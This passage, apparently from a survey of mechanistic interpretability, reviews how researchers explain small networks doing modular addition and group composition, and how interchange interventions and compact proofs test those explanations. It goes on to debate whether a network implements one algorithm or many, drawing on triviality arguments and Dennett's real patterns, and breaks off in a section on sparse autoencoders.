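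The evidence is weakest for the commitment about operations. The second step of the algorithm multiplies sines and cosines, but an MLP neuron only takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU. Nanda and colleagues showed that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow formulas containing such products, and that replacing them with the formulas raises the error by only 3%. They did this by running the network on every pair and fitting the results, which showed what went into the MLP and what came out, but not how the neurons computed one from the other.

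One later conjecture, prompted by work on other toy networks, was that the MLP uses the identity

*xy* = (*x*+*y*)²/4 − (*x*−*y*)²/4

For example, 3 × 2 = 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A neuron can easily compute *x*+*y* or *x*−*y*, and several ReLUs that switch on at different points can approximate the squaring function with short straight segments. The conjecture explained how a layer without multiplication could multiply, but did not establish that the trained neurons were arranged to do so. Researchers eventually confirmed a different explanation, which came from a variant of the network that does not need to multiply its inputs.

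### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can vary with the input, and others had constant attention, which always weights the two inputs equally. Both kinds learned to place the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used the trigonometric algorithm, which they named the clock, and that those with constant attention used a different one, which they named the pizza.

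The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on a circle and doubles its angle. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees from the top and 3 is at 90 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies at 15 degrees, and doubling this gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The numbers 6 and 7 also add to 1, but their midpoint lies on the other side of the centre, at 195 degrees. Doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is again 1 o'clock. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction.

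This weakness appears in the scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))
pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a constant-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when it had three.

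Two other results supported the distinction. Averaging gives both inputs equal weight, so a small change to either input's vector should have the same effect on the output. The two effects were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the one with ordinary attention. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

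If this is right, two networks can start with the same variables and give the same answers but perform different operations in between, so evidence for the variables doesn't establish which operations a network performs. Circular embeddings are not inevitable either. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments met their strict criterion for circular embeddings, and they left detailed analysis of the rest to future work.

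### The MLP as a numerical integral

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input, which confirmed that it doubles the angle but, again, did not explain how. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the MLP does this in networks with constant attention. They found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin rectangles.

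Each neuron responds mainly to one circle and has its own phase φ, an angle that determines which midpoints activate it most strongly. If the midpoint is at angle *s* = *w*(*a*+*b*)/2, the neuron's output is proportional to ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)). The weight from the neuron to answer *c* is proportional to cos(*wc* + 2φ). The product of the two is the height of one rectangle, and adding up the neurons approximates the integral

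∫ ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

taken over a full turn of φ. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. No neuron multiplies two inputs or doubles an angle. The doubling comes from the 2φ in the output weights, combined with the ReLU and the sum over many neurons.

Yip and colleagues checked this explanation against the weights. In the network they studied most closely, the phase in a neuron's output weights was almost exactly twice the phase in its input weights. The phases were also spread roughly evenly around the circle, as they must be for the rectangles to cover the whole curve. The neurons' sum differed from the true integral by only 3% to 5%.

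They then trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Within that group, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles. The explanation therefore fits most of these networks.

The work also showed that the form of a network's output is a poor guide to the operations that produced it, which weakens the evidence used to tell the clock and the pizza apart. The network's total scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula (*R*² of 0.98 against 0.86), although it has constant attention. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave adds to the correct answer's score where the pizza score fades, so the total resembles the output of a clock.

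The successive accounts of the MLP concern different networks, which makes it easy to overstate what researchers know about the original one.

| Account | Network | What remained opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Modulo 113, ordinary attention | How ReLU neurons produce the products |
| Difference of squares | Other toy networks | Whether neurons trained on modular addition work this way |
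| Zhong and colleagues | Modulo 59, constant and ordinary attention | How the MLP doubles the angle |
| Yip and colleagues | Modulo 59, constant attention | Why the errors of the individual rectangles largely cancel out |

### One algorithm at a higher level

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, argue that the clock and the pizza have more in common than their names suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* makes the more abstract argument, which builds on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

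The paper proposes that every network in the study does something similar with circles. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on it, and the correct answer is the one number in every circle's group. For 50 + 80, frequency 14 could barely separate the correct answer, 17, from 9 and 25, but the other frequencies could. This only approximates the theorem, because a prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to supply exact remainders.

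The evidence covers transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. In the plain MLPs, replacing the neurons with simple waves left accuracy intact. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, the networks learned frequencies that correspond to exact remainders more often than other frequencies. The paper leaves open why networks that learn their own input vectors use so few frequencies, and how many neurons each frequency requires.

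This account covers more networks than the clock or pizza algorithm does because it omits the steps where they differ. It is a template, like a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. Someone who knows only the template can't predict which pairs of numbers a damaged pizza network will get wrong. Whether such a template counts as the network's own algorithm depends on whether a network can run more than one algorithm at once.

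The second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), challenges the lower-level distinction directly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, they examined the inputs, before the ReLU, to a group of neurons that share a frequency. If attention had already multiplied the two numbers' coordinates, as the clock algorithm requires, these inputs would form a circle, with one point for each sum. Instead, they filled a disc of midpoints in both networks, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

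The two networks still respond differently to small changes in their inputs, so they are not identical. But the disc is more direct evidence about what reaches the MLP than anything inferred from the outputs. It is also relevant to the original network, which has ordinary attention and was the basis for the clock account. If that network's MLP also receives midpoints, the numerical integral may explain it too, although Yip and colleagues tested only networks with constant attention. All of these papers agree that the inputs lie on circles and that the output scores contain cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), but they describe the operations in between differently.

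### Networks that compose shuffles

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, combining shuffles of five objects. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and modular addition is another example. Researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer to take two shuffles and output their combination.

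*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It turns each of the two input elements into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the result with the matrix of each possible answer. The matrices come from irreducible representations, which are the smallest sets of matrices that multiply in the same pattern as the group's elements. For modular addition, these are rotations of a circle, and the algorithm reduces to the trigonometric one. In the paper's main network, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and discarding the rest did not hurt performance. As with modular addition, the paper did not explain how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

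*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gave a different account of the same kind of network. Some sets of shuffles, such as those that leave the first object in place, form smaller groups called subgroups. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed shuffle gives a coset, such as all the shuffles that move the first object to third place. The paper found that the inputs to nearly all neurons were almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. On this account, each neuron tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular set, and the network finds the answer by ruling out the other possibilities.

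Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described real properties of individual neurons, but not how the neurons work together. They noticed that the matrices of an irreducible representation can simply rearrange a small set of vectors. For shuffles of five objects, the simplest such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons, one for every pair. Every such neuron has both properties the earlier papers reported.

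Unlike the earlier accounts, the unified account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The common one needs only five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

Intervention experiments had not settled whether the coset account was correct. Its proponents had altered parts of the network and obtained results consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation.

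### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues turned to a stricter test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it. Running a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a lot of computation. A good explanation should shorten the proof by showing which inputs can be treated together. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof has to allow for whatever the explanation misses, and the guaranteed accuracy drops.

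In their version, Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other. They then calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. For any input where the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right. The share of such inputs is the guaranteed accuracy.

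Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. The table gives average results for both tasks.

| Task | What the proof relies on | Cost | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers | Nothing; it tries every input | 2⁴⁷ operations | 99.9% |
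| Largest of four numbers | The network splits into separate paths | 2²⁵ operations | 95.3% |
| Largest of four numbers | The fuller account of attention and copying | 2²¹ operations | 70.2% |
| Combining shuffles | Nothing; it tries every input | 2.20 seconds | 100% |
| Combining shuffles | The coset account | Not reported | 0% |
| Combining shuffles | The unified account | 0.75 seconds | 50.4% |

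The average of 50.4% combines very different results. The unified account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on shuffles, and guaranteed nothing for about half. They inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking neurons for some of the pairs. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described. Those descriptions, and even a look at the individual neurons, would therefore have missed the gap that the proofs revealed.

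A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour, but a low one is weaker evidence against it. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic towards the coset account. Small errors also accumulate. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying each of several matrices separately did little harm, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee useless. Yip and colleagues had the same problem with their integral, where their proof gives upper bounds on the error of 48% to 70%, roughly ten or more times the error they measured.

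Two descriptions at different levels could also both do well on the test, because it favors any description that shortens the proof and keeps the guarantee high.

### Are primitives known only in toy models?

Every network in this section is a toy model trained from scratch on a single mathematical task. These are the only networks for which researchers have a strong case for having identified the computational primitives. Even that case is often incomplete, and the explanations of the MLP in modular addition and of the shuffle networks each fail for a substantial share of the networks trained on the same task.

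Work from 2026 has widened the range of toy models but has not clearly gone beyond them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, that was given pictures of numbers and had to produce a picture of their sum. The model represented the pictures as waves, and an MLP layer combined them in a way consistent with the same trigonometric identities. This shows that the variables don't depend on transformers that process symbols, or on inputs given as numbers. But the model learned only modular addition, so it isn't a counterexample.

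Mistral 7B's circular representation of weekdays comes closer, because Mistral is a general language model and uses the circle to do modular addition. But researchers dispute whether it treats the circle as one variable or seven states, so the commitment about operations remains unmet.

Toy tasks are easier to interpret than language models because researchers know the exact mathematical rule the network must follow, they can test the network on every input, and a single circuit accounts for nearly all of its behavior. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that even their own small network took a lot of manual effort to analyze. Compact proofs also become harder, because errors can accumulate with each added layer. The lack of confirmed primitives in large models could therefore mean either that those models have no compact algorithm to find, or that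 they have one but the methods for confirming it only work on small networks.

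## Does a network implement one algorithm or many?

A network trained on modular addition can fit a detailed account of how its neurons combine angles, and also a more general template that leaves that step open. These accounts don't conflict, because the template only omits detail. It is harder to know what to think when two explanations are equally detailed, disagree about the steps, and fit the network equally well. Such cases suggest an argument that a network has no single true description:

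1. Researchers accept an explanation of a network if it passes a test of fit.
2. Several incompatible explanations of the same network pass the test.
3. Nothing else about the network favours one of them.
4. Therefore, there is no single algorithm to find.

If the argument works, there is no fact about which variables are a network's computational primitives, and researchers can only choose among abstractions.

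### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

The simplest way to test whether a network implements an algorithm is to compare their outputs, but algorithms with different steps often give the same answers. A stricter test is to also change the intermediate steps and compare the results. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the matching parts of the network.

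*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that the network computes *a* + *b*, stores the sum in a particular part of itself, and then adds *c*. An interchange intervention tests this by putting activations from one input into the network while it processes another.

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations from the part that should store *a* + *b*.
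2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite that part with the saved activations.
3. Make the same change to the algorithm by replacing its stored sum, 3, with 9. The algorithm then outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Count a match if the network also outputs 12, instead of its usual 6.

A single match is weak evidence that a network adds the numbers in a particular order. Swapping the stored sum from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives 12 whichever pair the network adds first, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart. Swapping from (4, 6, 9) instead distinguishes the three orders, because the output is 13, 15 or 16 depending on the pair.

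| What the chosen part stores | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* only | 9 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs. With inputs of three digits, that is a million ordered pairs. In practice, researchers test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

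The general definition is an equation:

τ(network after intervention *i*) = algorithm after intervention ω(*i*)

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone does not specify where each variable is in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, also assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

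Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search. This method learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps activations between inputs along the rotated axes. It optimizes the rotation so that the network's outputs after a swap match the hypothesized algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied this method to a version of GPT-2 they had trained to add three numbers perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could find only the complete total. In the layers between, *a* + *b* fit better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, but no partial sum fit every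 swap. They concluded that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They then combined several simple algorithms into one whose steps depend on the input, and found that covering more inputs made it less accurate.

Their experiment also shows how a hypothesis can pass too easily. The hypothesis that a layer stores the complete total scored perfectly in every layer, including the early ones. The swapped part was large enough to carry everything about the input that affects the answer, so swapping it changed the answer as predicted whether or not the network had already done the addition.

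Other interventions can be even more permissive. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

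### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one value for it. By their definition, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed test. They counted two explanations as incompatible if the explanations gave different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

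Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations in two ways.

- **Circuit first.** They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, consistent with the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 in total.
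- **Algorithm first.** They took two logical formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched each formula's intermediate steps. Both formulas passed every interchange intervention, and the researchers found 159 perfect matches in all.

The two formulas are "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They have the same output but different intermediate steps, and a single neuron's activity can be consistent with more than one of these steps. Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of the two inputs, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four cases. The neuron computes "A or B" if researchers count anything above 0.5 as "on", but "A and B" if they set the threshold at 1.5. Nothing in the neuron's activity favours either threshold, although how later neurons respond to it might.

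Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to about 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

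These counts support the claim that incompatible explanations can pass the same test, but they probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a neuron that doesn't affect the result. Also, testing a circuit by removing everything else shows only what it can do alone, not what it contributes when the whole network runs.

Suppose a network has two pathways, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Each pathway passes as a complete explanation when tested alone. Removing one pathway, then the other, and then both would show that the network contains two, so each explanation was incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends richer interventions. It distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, in which the data are too limited to choose between models. The remedy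 for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation.

Similar ambiguity occurs in ordinary language models. Yavuz gave three models two-step questions, such as identifying the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and then naming its capital. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (such as France) to the correct one (Paris). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

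This doesn't mean that the models used two algorithms. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so each subset may have contributed enough to the same overall shift. Separate subsets were also more common when the model was less confident, in 13 of 15 cases compared with 4 of 13, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. When a model is nearly undecided, a smaller shift can change its answer, so more subsets can do it.

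### When any map is allowed

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the problem becomes much worse without limits on how researchers translate activations into variables. Distributed alignment search uses only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps of any complexity.

A simple circuit shows how a complicated map can find a variable that the system never computes. Take a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One natural algorithm has three steps:

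1. Check whether the first pair matches, and call the result *P*.
2. Check whether the second pair matches, and call the result *Q*.
3. Answer "yes" if *P* and *Q* are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a different circuit, which computes *P* and then works out the final answer directly from all four objects. It never compares the second pair on its own, so it has no separate step for *Q*. But *Q* is "yes" exactly when *P* and the final answer are equal, so a map can recover *Q* from those two values. With this map, the first algorithm is an abstraction of the circuit.

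Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
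- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain why such a map can exist. If a layer still contains the whole input, a powerful enough map can calculate any variable of the algorithm from it. After a swap, the map can convert the new values back into an activation vector that makes the network output whatever the algorithm would. The map therefore computes the algorithm's steps, and the network need not use any of them.

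The theorem only establishes that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, linear maps matched the natural algorithm much less well in the last layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Whether the variables seemed hard to find in the last layer therefore depended on the choice of map.

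They also tested untrained networks with random parameters. On the task with two pairs, non-linear maps reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy. For language models, they used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose the answer. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, although these models could not do the task. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network uses the algorithm, or even that it can solve the problem without the intervention.

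Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A test that allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but allowing any map makes the test meaningless. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

### Does a rock implement every computation?

Philosophers debated a similar question about physical objects long before interpretability research. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computer that moves between a fixed set of states. In a related argument in 1992, John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

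Suppose a program passes through state A, then B, then A again. A rock is always changing slightly, so its physical condition is different at three successive moments. Someone can label its condition at the first and third moments "A" and at the second "B". The rock then passes through the same sequence as the program, but only because the labels were chosen after the fact to fit.

David Chalmers replied that implementing a computation requires more than passing through the right sequence of states. A computer running the program would also have behaved correctly from other starting states or with other inputs, but the labels for the rock cover only what actually happened. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect each other in the same way.

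Interchange interventions check for these things by changing one variable at a time and comparing the result with what the algorithm would do, so causal abstraction seemed to avoid the problem. But Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument, because it satisfies causal requirements of this kind. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim that a rock implements every automaton. It covers only algorithms that solve the same task as the network, so it does not imply that a network trained to add also plays chess.

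### What could favour one explanation

The argument against a single algorithm also requires that nothing else about the network favours one of the explanations that pass, but researchers have proposed several things that might.

Allowing only linear maps excludes the non-linear ones that made untrained language models appear to follow the algorithm. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score with linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas the score with the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps can also find multi-dimensional representations such as the weekday circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard say there is no known case of a pretrained language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do.

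Linear maps are a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for them is partly circular because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would miss non-linear variables. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may supply part of the solution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random parameters. If the explanation fits that network equally well, the fit is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

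A map that has only memorised how to produce the right outputs should fail on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on sentences with names absent from training, accuracy was low. The maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so whether a test exposes memorisation can depend on what is new about its inputs.

In their defence of computational explanation, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists, even a complicated one, because the map lets researchers control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm explains much. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child compares two shapes or two faces by checking whether they match, the child should also succeed with two arrows, provided they can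 tell up from down. An explanation that works only for the original pictures doesn't describe a general ability to recognise sameness.

Generalisation is the most useful of these standards because it gives researchers a reason to care which explanation is right, but it cannot guarantee a single answer. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, points out that an abstraction can hold for *n* inputs and fail on the next one, unless one assumes something about how the system behaves on other inputs. Two explanations may also generalise equally well. The XOR network has only four combinations of inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so researchers have almost no new inputs on which to test explanations of it.

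Shorter explanations have less room to contain a memorised list of answers, and compact proofs favour explanations that make a network quicker to check. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one extra component. An explanation's length also depends on which operations count as single steps. "A or B, but not both" takes three logic gates if "not both" counts as one gate, while the equivalent "A without B, or B without A" takes five if each "not" counts separately. If gates can reverse their inputs for free, both take three.

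The length of an explanation also depends on the map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. A three-step algorithm is not a short explanation if the map is a large neural network. Counting the length of both the algorithm and the map would penalise the maps that work on untrained networks, but researchers would still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a longer map. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off and never agreed on a solution.

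*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit for a task should stay similar across inputs and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole attention and MLP blocks stayed similar across inputs, but unrelated tasks shared most of the same blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between unrelated tasks but varied too much across inputs for the same task. The two requirements can therefore show that a description is too coarse or too fine. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits also changed with the researcher's choice of analysis, even when each choice was defensible, and that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

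### Counting equivalent explanations as one

Some explanations that look different might be equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. With this definition, researchers could ask whether two networks work the same way before they can explain how either one works.

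Nobody can list every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the task, then check whether a network's representations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If similarity does not distinguish the two groups, the score is near 1.

The method was tested on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test used six hand-written algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method therefore detected similarities between related algorithms as well as exact matches.

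It also gave plausible results for language models choosing the right name, a task for which earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way.

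Equivalence removes duplicates, but it doesn't show that only one explanation is left. Sorting and counting, for example, remain different algorithms, as they should. Researchers using the method must also identify which parts of a network don't matter, which requires finding a circuit first. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of permitted maps matters here too, because without restrictions, every circuit would count as an implementation under a sufficiently uninformative interpretation.

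*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers can check whether SAEs, probes and distributed alignment search find equivalent representations, without having to assume that any of them has found the true one. Agreement would be some evidence that the result does not depend on the method, but methods that share an assumption, such as linearity, could agree and all be wrong.

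### The realist reply

One explanation of a network may be right even if researchers cannot tell which one. To conclude that the network implements no single algorithm, they would need to show that *no possible evidence* about it would favour one explanation, and the experiments so far have tested only particular methods.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend a realist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They propose that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. On their account, a good mechanistic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, describes how one step causes the next, and makes falsifiable claims. It must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, so an explanation that reaches the right outputs by different steps is unfaithful, even if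 it is useful.

This is a good reply to explanations that pass only because a test ignores most of the network. In the circuit that never compares the second pair of objects, for example, a realist can say that the map has added the variable *Q*. Realism is less helpful when two descriptions group the same intermediate steps differently. The parameters determine what every neuron does, but they don't specify which groups of neurons are variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the claim that people can understand the explanations inside networks as a conjecture that the field depends on.

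The realist view also allows a network to run more than one algorithm. A network could run two pathways at once, or use different steps for different inputs, as Pîslar and colleagues suspected of GPT-2. In those cases "many algorithms" would be the true description, and an explanation that mentioned only one would be incomplete.

### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between these views in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He held that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail. The pattern is real even if nobody has a use for it or notices it. But the same data may contain several real patterns, and there may be no further fact about which is the right one.

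Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. These two rules determine everything that happens. Yet certain groups of five cells, called gliders, re-form one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where a glider will be after 400 steps by counting 100 squares, without working out the state of every cell. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but the prediction works because they are a real regularity in how the grid behaves.

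The prediction can also fail, for example if the glider hits another object. Dennett allowed that one person might prefer a simple pattern with more exceptions, while another prefers a complicated pattern with fewer. Both people can predict much better than chance, and neither has to be mistaken about what is there.

On this view, several algorithms can be real descriptions of one network, but not every algorithm can. A map that takes more detail to specify than it saves does not reveal a pattern, which rules out the elaborate maps that fit untrained networks. Unlike realism, this view doesn't imply that one of the remaining descriptions is the network's own algorithm. A short description could predict a network's answers very well but get its intermediate steps wrong, so for claims about causes, the data that the pattern compresses must include the results of interventions.

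The view also suggests why it may be unusually hard to find a single algorithm for XOR. A four-row table describes XOR completely, so a formula with three or more gates is hardly any shorter, and many formulas do about equally well. Modular addition has thousands of possible sums, and an explanation that covers them with a few circles is much shorter than a full table. Rival explanations should therefore become rarer as a task gives a network more structure to capture. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained networks on several logic gates, which fits that prediction. But they also found thousands of circuits in their digit classifier, so a larger network and more complex data are not enough to eliminate rival explanations.

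## From memorised cases to general variables

Accurate descriptions of a network can differ in how finely they divide its inputs. The finest lists what the network does with each input. A case analysis is coarser because it groups inputs that the network treats alike into classes, but it doesn't give the rule that unites the classes. A description in general variables gives that rule. If the network computes with those variables, they are its computational primitives.

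Suppose a network names the object in a picture, and the object is always a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. Researchers with five pictures of each type could describe one of the network's layers using two properties (colour and shape), four object types or twenty individual pictures. If they built the network by hand so that this layer computes colour and shape and the next layer combines them into a name, the two properties are the computational primitives. The other two descriptions also fit every picture.

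### Why sparsity favours the object types

Suppose the first entry of the layer's activation vector is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for cubes and −1 for eggs. Red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs then sit at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. An SAE with four latents could reconstruct them in two ways. For simplicity, assume its offsets are zero and every latent's direction has length one.

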